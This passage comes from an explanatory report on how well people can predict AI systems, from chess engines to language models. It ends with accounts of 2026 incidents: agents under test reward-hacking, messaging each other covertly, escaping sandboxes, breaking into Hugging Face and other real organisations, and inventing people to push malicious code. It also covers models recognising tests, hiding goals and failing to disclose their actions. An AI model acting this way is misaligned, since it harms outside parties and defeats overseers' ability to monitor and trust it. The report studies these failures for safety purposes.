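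These results have some important weaknesses as evidence, though. Maia and Leela use the same type of network, which may partly explain why they agree. The positions came from amateurs' games, and an engine might steer towards positions where its moves are harder to guess when playing its own games. Regan, Biswas and Zhou found in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess* that people prefer positions with fewer reasonable options, so games between engines may well contain more difficult choices. The match rate also counts every miss equally, but a strong engine may win because of the few moves that a weaker player would never consider.

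A gap in skill also can't explain all the failed predictions. The strongest Leela and the strongest Stockfish both played very well but agreed on only 47% of moves. Two experts with different methods can fail to predict each other's moves about as often as a weaker player fails to predict theirs.

No published study seems to have asked people to predict both engines' and human players' moves under the same conditions. In a fairly simple experiment, researchers could show club players positions from games by grandmasters, by an engine weakened to grandmaster level and by the same engine at full strength, and ask for the probability of each move. Comparing predictions for the grandmasters and the weakened engine would show the effect of an unfamiliar way of playing, while comparing predictions for the two versions of the engine would show the effect of greater skill. Until then, Maia's agreement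 with the engines is only an indirect substitute for such a study.

### AlphaGo's move 37

The best-known example of a game program surprising experts is AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol. The probability of 1 in 10,000 often quoted for this move was the program's estimate of the chance that a human would play it, not the chance that AlphaGo would.

AlphaGo could estimate how likely a human was to play a move because its developers had first trained it on thousands of games by human experts, according to Google DeepMind. It then improved by playing against versions of itself. When choosing a move, it combined its estimate of which moves were likely with a forecast of who would win. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* argues that AlphaGo must have rated Move 37 very highly to choose it despite the low probability that a human would play it. The post also suggests that,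 after training, the only remaining randomness was in how AlphaGo sampled possible continuations. A developer with a copy could therefore have run it on the same position many times and estimated how often it would play the move.

Anyone who expected AlphaGo to play like a person, and who shared its estimate of human play, would have given the move a probability of 1 in 10,000, which amounts to 13.3 bits of surprise. The move is therefore a good example of how badly people can predict a program when they imagine a human in its place. But Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which he won, also got an estimate of 1 in 10,000, so by this measure it was just as surprising as AlphaGo's.

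These two moves are famous because they were unusual, so they are a poor guide to how surprising either player was in general. The average surprise over the roughly 500 moves AlphaGo made in the match would be much better evidence.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

An observer may find a program's moves less surprising after studying the program. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether four top grandmasters could learn ideas from AlphaZero that human players did not already use. All four held or had held world championship titles.

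The researchers found the ideas by looking for patterns in AlphaZero's internal numbers that distinguished the lines of play it chose from lines it had considered and rejected. They kept a pattern only if an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. They then found positions in which each remaining idea, or "concept", led to AlphaZero's move, and used these as puzzles.

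Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then saw AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those puzzles and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
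| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and did worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to attack, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the opponent's king so much that AlphaZero could later sacrifice its queen. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the idea "clever". He had missed the strategy but could understand it once he saw it, which is the milder form of cognitive uncontainability.

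The study suggests that very little training can make AlphaZero somewhat more predictable to experts. It is weak evidence about how much, because it had only four participants and no comparison group that studied ordinary AlphaZero positions. Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that the first round may simply have taught the players to look for stranger moves. But the scores may understate what the players learned. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), reported that in the last round players often mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose another. If asked to predict AlphaZero instead, they could have given that move a substantial probability.

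The researchers also chose novel concepts for the puzzles, so the initial score of 25% does not measure how often grandmasters would match AlphaZero in ordinary positions. They rejected 97.6% of the candidate concepts when they tested whether another program could learn them. Many of the rejected concepts may have been familiar or too specific to be useful, but some could have been impossible for people to learn.

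Other evidence suggests that AlphaZero understands chess partly as people do. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and AlphaZero's internal representations, although it was trained without human games. People who studied its games also noticed habits, such as advancing the pawns at the edges of the board. A player who knows this can expect such an advance without knowing when it will come.

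### Games and the open world

This convergence may come partly from chess itself. AlphaZero and human players try to win under the same rules, so they have reason to discover some of the same ideas. A superintelligence and a person might have much less in common if their goals differed.

An 800-point rating gap helps predict the outcome of a game only because we know that both players want to win. If we didn't know the stronger agent's goal, the gap would be of little use for predicting the outcome.

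Games also make it unusually easy to learn from failed predictions. A player can lose to an engine repeatedly, study every defeat and start again from the same position. People may not be able to do this with a powerful AI system if its first serious mistake does permanent damage.

Finally, experts did not expect AlphaGo's move 37, but anyone could have listed it beforehand among the legal moves, whereas nobody can list every possible action in business or war.

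## Experiments on predicting language models

A language model can produce any text, so few people would try to forecast its replies word for word. Researchers have instead tried to predict narrower things, such as whether a model will answer a question correctly, what further training will do to it, and how often it will do something rare and harmful.

### Where a model will succeed

People who use a language model usually try it on a few tasks and guess from the results what else it can do. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied these guesses in an online survey. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to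 logic puzzles.

People mostly kept their first estimate when questions were paired at random, because they saw no connection between the two. When they did change it, the changes followed regular patterns. Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs of questions would change people's minds. Its AUC was 0.81, meaning it ranked a pair that changed minds above one that did not 81% of the time. Guessing scores 0.5, and a simple rule based only on whether the model's answer was right scored 0.60.

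People seem to judge a model much as they judge a person, expecting that if it can do university physics, it can also do school arithmetic. This expectation failed for Meta's Llama 2, which answered a question about consumer spending correctly and then got a basic sum wrong. It also kept track of footballers swapping positions in one puzzle but failed on another with almost the same wording.

Vafa and colleagues then used BERT to estimate what people would expect of eight real models, and scored those expectations against the models' answers:

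score = *tb* + α(1 − *t*)(1 − *b*)

Here *t* is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, *b* is the probability of success that people would expect, and α is the weight on wrong answers. A user with a given α should rely on the model only when *b* is at least α/(1 + α), so α = 1 means a threshold of 50% and α = 99 a threshold of 99%. After rescaling so that the best possible score is 1, they found:

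| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, scored best for a user who needs to be only 50% sure and worst for one who needs to be 99% sure. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

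The difference at 99% is small, though. At that threshold nearly all the weight falls on wrong answers, so the score roughly measures how much people would have doubted the model on the questions it got wrong. People would have given Alpaca and GPT-4 each about a 60% chance of success on the questions it failed. GPT-4's errors were therefore hardly more unexpected than Alpaca's, and it made fewer of them. Each score also comes from only 500 sampled pairs of questions, so chance may explain some of the difference.

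In *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found that questions that are easier for people are also easier for models, which should help users predict when a model will succeed. But making models larger and training them to follow instructions did not produce a range of easy questions where either the model made no errors or people could spot them. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, commenting for Science Media Centre Spain, noted that these models tended to give plausible wrong answers instead of avoiding the question. Schellaert concludes in AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* that user supervision won't solve the problem, because people rely on models too much.

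Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of examples of similar failures in newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because they selected only failures, the examples show that the problem persisted but not how common it was, and those models are now old too.

*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) examined how well models estimate the probability of an outcome in individual cases. Accuracy varied greatly between tasks based on the same dataset, so a user cannot assume that a model that does well on one medical question, for example, will do well on another. The models' probabilities were poorly calibrated, but the models were more accurate when they gave more extreme probabilities, so a user could learn when to ignore them.

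A model can also forecast its own success. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families for the probability that they would solve each of 1,140 programming tasks, before they attempted any. Most did better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve. More capable models were better at this only in the Claude family, and most Claude models still did worse than several Llama and GPT models. The experiment didn't let models reason before forecasting, since they could otherwise have solved the task first and then reported that they would succeed.

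Greater capability therefore doesn't reliably improve a model's self-knowledge. It is less clear whether greater capability makes models harder for people to predict, because nobody seems to have repeated the survey by Vafa and colleagues with the models of 2026.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Developers also misjudge models. They often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a small set of examples to change how it does one job. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that a model they had fine-tuned to write code with security flaws also gave harmful and hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, which they had not trained it to do. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

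Imagining a person in the model's place would have helped little in predicting this result, because an employee ordered to write faulty code doesn't normally start calling for the enslavement of humanity. People were surprised because they lacked a theory of how training on one task affects behaviour on others. Superior intelligence had little to do with it, since people could easily understand the hostile answers once they saw them.

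After fine-tuning that causes emergent misalignment, a model gives much worse answers to some questions than to others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, as it read each question before fine-tuning. They could use these activations to predict how well aligned its answer to that question would be after fine-tuning.

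They also compared how fine-tuning changed the activations for the training examples and for unrelated test questions. The changes overlapped to a moderate or high degree, which helps explain why training on one subject affects others. They then varied the learning schedule to see whether the model could learn the narrow task without the broad damage. No schedule they tried clearly improved the model's behaviour while letting it learn the task equally well.

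This is encouraging for developers trying to predict how their models will behave, because some of the relevant information was in the model before anything went wrong. But someone presumably had to study models that had already gone wrong to learn which activations mattered. The method can help forecast where a known side effect will appear. There is no evidence that it would have revealed the side effect before anyone had seen it.

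### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Even a model's mistakes are predictable if it always makes the same ones. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether more capable models fail more consistently. They ran each model many times on the same question and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

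incoherence = variance / error

Suppose a question has four options, of which A is correct, and three models each answer it ten times. The Brier score, one way to measure the error, is 0 here for a right answer and 2 for a wrong one. Bias² is the sum of the squared differences between how often the model chose each option and how often it should have. A model that answers A four times and B six times has a bias² of (1 − 0.4)² + 0.6² = 0.72. The last column of the table shows the average surprise for an observer who knows how often the model gives each answer.

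| Ten answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B ten times | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| A four times, B six times | 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.4 | 0.97 bits |
| A four times, B, C and D twice each | 1.2 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.6 | 1.92 bits |

The model that always answers B is useless but perfectly predictable. The other two are equally accurate, but the one that spreads its errors over three options is harder to predict, even for someone who has watched it for a long time.

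Hägele and colleagues used a related measure for most of their results and found similar patterns with the Brier score. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, collecting at least 30 answers per question. The tests covered science, general knowledge, repairing real software, and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. On one of the most extreme questions, Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers almost every time.

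The most consistent finding, across every model and kind of task, was that errors were more incoherent on questions that the model reasoned about for longer. Harder questions usually take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were considerably more incoherent.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. As size increased, the incoherence of their errors fell on easy questions but stayed the same or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. Reasoning length predicted incoherence better than model size did.

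In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may therefore look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

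Averaging several answers makes a model more consistent, because variance is inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged. Averaging four runs of the most scattered model in the table would reduce its variance from 0.72 to 0.18 and its incoherence from 0.6 to 0.27. However, averaging requires repeated attempts, which are not possible for an action that cannot be undone.

### What incoherence leaves out

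The paper drew much criticism. In *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, RobertM, a writer on the forum LessWrong, objects that incoherence measures the mix of errors but not their number. By that measure, a model that almost never errs can be highly incoherent, and a broken program that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent.

The formula for the software tests strengthens this objection. Suppose a model passes a single test with probability *p*. Its error is 1 − *p*, its bias² is (1 − *p*)² and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Its incoherence, which is the variance divided by the error, is therefore *p*, the same as its success rate. On a single test, a model that passes 90% of the time has a higher incoherence (0.9) than one that passes 10% of the time (0.1). The measure is more informative over many tests with different pass rates, but a rise in it still isn't necessarily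 bad.

One of the researchers replied that "coherence" was a confusing word and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. They also agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence, and revised their blog post. Hägele and colleagues now describe the relationship between intelligence and incoherence as inconsistent.

RobertM also complained that results about model size were reported selectively. For Google's Gemma 3 models, incoherence fell as size increased on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest group. According to the reply, two of the three kinds of evidence showed incoherence rising robustly with size. But one of those was the experiment with very small networks, and the other was a survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence and six others ranked them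 by coherence. Evidence from actual language models should count for more, and that evidence is mixed.

The finding about length has held up better, though its cause is disputed. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that it may come from the questions. A long chain of reasoning can plausibly support more of the possible answers than a short one can, so the answers from longer attempts would vary more, whichever model made them. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that incoherence combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. Someone can use the finding to predict what will happen on long tasks without knowing its cause, but would need to know the cause to extend it to superintelligence.

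Critics and defenders also disagree about whether the results are evidence against hidden goals. One defender argues that a very competent system with a wrong goal would know how to achieve it, so its failures should point in the same direction each time. Mostly random failures would then be some evidence that a model is not such a system. RobertM replies that a model that hid its goal could look incoherent but friendly for as long as anyone was measuring it. Hägele and colleagues' measure would count a model's pursuit of a hidden goal as bias, but only if the model pursued it during the test.

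Other evidence suggests that larger models are more consistent in what they say they want. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and looked for cycles, in which a model prefers *a* to *b*, *b* to *c*, and *c* to *a*. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form cycles. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did. The researchers also scored each outcome by how much the model seemed to value it. These scores predicted new choices more accurately for larger models.

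The two findings are compatible, because a model can have stable preferences and still make scattered mistakes on a long task. The result on preferences supports the argument that a more rational agent is easier to predict once an observer knows what it wants. But that result concerns choices between described outcomes, and a model may act differently on a real task.

### Smooth trends and uneven abilities

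Developers can forecast some properties of a model before they train it. The best known is training loss, the model's average surprise at the next word, or piece of a word, in its training text. Loss falls smoothly as the number of parameters *N* grows, roughly according to a power law:

loss ∝ *N*^(−α)

If α were 0.1, every tenfold increase in model size would cut the loss by about 21%, since 10^(−0.1) ≈ 0.79. A developer can fit the curve to small models and use it to predict a large model's loss before training it. Similar laws hold for the amount of training data and computing power.

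*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) contrasts this regularity with the difficulty of predicting a model's specific capabilities and outputs. It argues that predictable progress encourages companies to build such models quickly, while the difficulty of predicting what a particular model will do makes the consequences of its release hard to foresee.

One reason for the difference is that loss is an average over a huge number of words, so irregularities cancel out. An ability may depend on a tiny fraction of those words, and it may also require many correct steps in a row. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and a model's chance of getting each step right is independent of the others. If its accuracy per step rises from 80% to 90% and then to 99%, its chance of completing the whole task rises from about 1% to 12% and then to 82%. Someone who measured only completed tasks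 would see an ability appear suddenly, even if accuracy per step had improved gradually.

A low loss also doesn't make a model easy to predict, because loss measures how well the model predicts what people write and doesn't directly measure how predictable the model's own output is to people.

Researchers now look for regularities that are closer to abilities people care about. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates how difficult a task is from which models succeed at it, then converts that difficulty into the time a person would need. By this measure, leading models released in 2025 succeeded half the time at tasks that take a person roughly one to two and a half hours. The length of task that leading models could manage was doubling about every six months.

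Forecasts depend heavily on the rate of such a trend. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) gives a doubling time of roughly four months for the length of task that AI can do. At that rate, the length grows 64-fold in two years, compared with 16-fold if it doubled every six months. Even a perfect trend would leave much uncertainty about individual tasks. An observer who knows only that a model succeeds at half of all two-hour tasks has a full bit of uncertainty about whether it will succeed at the next one.

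### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

For safety, average performance may matter less than the worst things a model does. Developers usually test a new model on hundreds or thousands of queries, but users may send it billions. If a harmful response has a 1 in 100,000 chance of following any given query, a test with 1,000 queries will probably miss it. Over 100,000 queries, the chance of at least one harmful response is

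1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100,000 ≈ 63%

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, got more information from a small test by estimating the probability that each query would produce a harmful behaviour, even if it had not yet done so. Researchers can estimate this probability by repeated sampling, and for some outputs they can calculate it directly from the model. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but a few queries are much riskier than the rest.

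Jones and colleagues found that the riskiest query's probability of producing the behaviour, *p*, rises with the number of queries, and that −log *p* falls roughly as a power of that number. They fitted this relationship to the ten riskiest queries in the test and extrapolated it to larger numbers of queries.

Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The surprise has fallen by a third, from 19.9 bits to 13.3. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 will have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 a chance of about 1 in 60. The developer would have learned of a serious risk without seeing a harmful response.

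In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues tested four Anthropic models with queries that sought instructions for making 19 dangerous substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast how likely the worst query in a set of 10,000 to 90,000 was to elicit the instructions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high because they make developers overconfident.

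Jones and colleagues also tested ordinary instructions that told a model to act as an assistant in fields such as sales or medicine. They asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. On average, their forecast of the highest probability of a bad answer was off by 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. However, a model's answers to such questions may differ from what it does when it can act.

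*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) addresses the same problem. It estimates the risk of individual queries, then forecasts the chance that at least one of *n* new queries will exceed a given level of risk. If a fraction *q* of all queries exceeds that level, the chance is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

These methods predict the statistics of a model's behaviour, so they don't require anyone to understand the model. But like any estimate from repeated tests, they depend on the test queries being a fair sample of later ones. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users change their behaviour, as people trying to misuse a model will. The study's largest forecasts covered hundreds of thousands of queries. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions, but checking this directly would be too expensive.

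### Beyond human level

Some of these methods work only if people can judge the answers. Measuring bias requires knowing the right answer, and forecasting harmful responses requires recognising harm. People may not be able to do either with a superintelligence. They could still measure how much its answers vary from run to run, because that doesn't require knowing which answer is right.

Extending today's trends is also risky. One of the Hot Mess researchers defends it by arguing that measured relationships should predict superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. That argument is reasonable for trends that have held over a wide range of models, such as the trend in training loss, but weak for the relationship between model size and incoherence, which already differs between families of models and between easy and hard questions.

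Language models already predict the next word better than people do. People read more slowly when a word surprises them, so psychologists use how improbable a language model rates each word to explain how people read. Oh and Linzen (2025) report in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* that as models became better at predicting words over the last few years, their ratings became worse at explaining human reading. Oh and Linzen attribute this to the models' enormous training data and superior memory, which let them predict words that people can't.

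This is only one skill, but it is relevant to the hope that learning from human writing will keep AI systems human-like. The models learned from human text throughout, yet on this measure they became less like people as they surpassed human performance. If the same happened with more important skills, then as an AI improved, it would become harder to predict by imagining what a knowledgeable person would do.

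No published study seems to have tested whether people predict language models less accurately than they predict each other. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) comes fairly close. It compared how accurately people and a program predicted the actions of scripted characters and human players in a simple construction game. People did particularly well when a character was pursuing a goal, while the program did better with repetitive routines. But the scripted characters were much simpler than language models.

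A small change to the survey by Vafa and colleagues could directly test whether language models are harder to predict than people. Researchers could show participants one answer from a person or a language model, say which it was, and ask for the probability that the same person or model would answer another question correctly. If the people and models had similar overall scores, researchers could see whether models are harder to predict because they are unfamiliar. Repeating the survey with stronger models would show whether the difference in predictability grows with capability.

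## What AI systems in use have done that their developers did not foresee

Developers also make predictions without writing them down. A company that leaves an AI agent connected to the internet during a test is in effect predicting that the agent won't attack strangers. Several such predictions proved wrong in the summer of 2026. In the best-documented cases, developers or government testers were measuring what a model could do, with some of its usual safeguards switched off, but the agents attacked real companies and people.

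### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An AI agent here is a language model that can act on a computer, for instance by running commands. OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit security flaws in software, and had meant to keep the agents off the internet. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model and says its model GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

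OpenAI allowed three outsiders from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave each other messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

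Researchers had foreseen part of this. They have long known about reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, such as a program that put a bucket over its head to avoid seeing dry tomato plants, and OpenAI was studying the problem a decade ago. Anyone familiar with it could have predicted that some agents would try to cheat, especially on impossible tasks. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved in OpenAI's internal tests. Those 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents were also more likely to join the message board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. A forecaster could use both patterns to judge where cheating is likely, though OpenAI found them only afterwards.

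The scale and organisation of the cheating were much harder to foresee. Agents with separate tasks divided up the work, and some ran experiments that risked failing their own task to get information for the other agents. OpenAI calls this the first known case of an automated group of agents attacking without authorisation. Someone who predicted each agent separately, or who imagined a single dishonest employee, would have missed it.

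Investigators still disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face's investigators believed the agents were looking for solutions to the test, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, and OpenAI also describes them as trying to find answers online. Wijk and colleagues, who had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, concluded that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they thought it would read their records and reject any answer they had got by cheating. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have handed in their answers without the attack.

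If that is right, the agents attacked because of a false belief. An observer who knew how the scorer worked and that the agents were trying to pass would have expected them to submit the answers and stop. To predict the attack, the observer would also have had to know about the false belief. Vingean uncertainty arises when an agent notices something the observer has missed, but on this point the agents were less well informed than OpenAI.

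OpenAI also had warnings. In May, during training, an agent that couldn't reach a file it needed left a note asking other agents for it, and others began to find and write similar notes. By 26 May, an internal team had noticed an agent using the message board and some agents getting onto the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged the ExploitGym agents, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal service and shut it down, then resumed its cyber tests two days later. The leaders of incident response had still not realised that the agents were using a message board, or why it mattered.

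When OpenAI later reviewed its training records, it found that cheating had become more common over the training runs that contributed to the attack. It believes its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That claim benefits from hindsight, since OpenAI improved its monitoring after learning what to look for. But a large part of the failure was that nobody had combined what different people in the company already knew. Someone who had seen all of that information would have found the agents' behaviour less surprising.

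OpenAI detected a later incident of the same kind faster. In July, it had taken 11 days from the agents' first access to the internet to notice the suspicious activity that led it to discover the attack. California, which sued the company in November 2026, alleges that another agent escaped its test environment on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK's account of the complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. By September, OpenAI had good reason to expect such an escape but still did not prevent it.

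### Real targets in simulated exercises

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched the records of its own cyber tests for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of three real organisations in six of 141,006 runs. The models' task was to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a piece of data. Their instructions stated that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that helped run the tests. They mostly assumed that the real computers they found were part of the exercise.

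It takes no insight to predict that a model will attack a target when its instructions tell it to. The developers failed to predict their own mistake, and that error was human. It was also hard to predict what each model would do when it saw signs that the target was real, because the three models involved reacted differently:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real, but carried on attacking.
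- **Claude Mythos 5** reasoned that publishing a booby-trapped software package would be wrong if the internet was real. It then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The package ran on 15 real systems.
- **An unreleased research model** stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

Anthropic thinks a human in Mythos 5's place would probably have realised that the exercise had become real. If so, anyone who predicted the model's behaviour by imagining a person in its place would have been wrong because the model's judgement was poor. The newest of the three models behaved best, but Anthropic warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

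On 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered a similar problem in its own work. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press for the code's approval. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

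AISI had given the agents internet access so it could measure their full abilities. It had judged this risk acceptable with earlier models, and admits it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed this instruction. AISI writes that the behaviour occurred "to an extent and severity we did not anticipate". It was relying on what it had learned from weaker versions, as Kasparov did before his second match with Deep Blue.

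The proportion of runs in which something went wrong differed enormously:

| Test runs | Number of runs | Runs with an incident | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's review, all models | 141,006 | 6 | 0.004% |
| AISI, Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| AISI, five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

These figures aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic counted break-ins and AISI counted any unsanctioned action. But Mythos 5 appears in both sets of tests, and the contrast suggests that a model's rate of misbehaviour varies with the situation. AISI's task was very hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the task. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, because some agents went beyond the task even when they had everything they needed.

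AISI's runs were also not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them, so one agent's behaviour could have raised the count for several runs. The lack of incidents in the other five models' 44 runs is also weak evidence, because even if those runs had been independent and equally risky, the true incident rate could be as high as about 7%.

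Anthropic's much lower rate makes such runs easy to miss. A random sample of 1,000 of its runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. A developer could therefore check many runs and reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that nothing had happened.

### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises it is being tested. This makes test results a less reliable guide to how the model will behave in use, because it may behave differently during a test, just as a driver may slow down near a speed camera. This can happen without a secret plan, since the model may have learned in training that certain kinds of question call for especially careful answers.

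Suppose a model recognises a fraction *d* of its tests and always behaves well in those. In the other tests, and in use, it misbehaves at a rate *r*. The tests will then show a failure rate of (1 − *d*)*r*, so the 95% limit of 3/*n* for *n* independent tests without a failure becomes

*r* < 3 / (*n*(1 − *d*))

For a million tests, the limit on *r* rises from 3 in a million to 30 in a million if the model recognises 90% of them as tests, and to 3,000 in a million if it recognises 99.9%. If it recognises all of them, the tests set no limit on *r*, however many the developer runs.

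Researchers can estimate *d* by asking models to tell tests from real use. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues did this with a mix of test material and records of real conversations and tasks. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing. Models have improved a great deal since then, so current ones can probably do better. The study measured how well models distinguish tests from real use when asked, which may differ from how often they do so unprompted or act on it. The International AI Safety Report 2026 warned that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

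Anthropic's incidents show that recognising a test can make a model behave worse, although the usual worry is that a model will behave better in tests than in use. Its models correctly believed that Anthropic was testing them, but they also assumed that everything they could reach was part of the test, which was false and made attacking seem harmless. A model that had learned to treat strange situations as simulations might make the same mistake in ordinary use. AISI still cannot say how far its agents believed they were in a fictional scenario, so they could behave better or worse in use than its results suggest.

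Tests also differ from public use in ways unrelated to what the model believes. OpenAI ran ExploitGym without the instructions and safeguards it gives its public models. It later found that adding ChatGPT's standard instructions and software could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during the test by a factor of more than 100. The July test therefore overstates how likely ChatGPT would be to do this for an ordinary user. It may be a better guide to what happens inside AI companies, where researchers often run models without those protections.

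Developers can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognises when it is being tested, but GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored better on alignment tests than GPT-5.6 Sol. With less monitorable reasoning, developers have more difficulty checking how much of the improvement comes from the model recognising the tests.

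### A model that failed its tests

Testing sometimes gives a warning in time. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and had sometimes gone beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. In some tests, it had not accurately disclosed what it had done.

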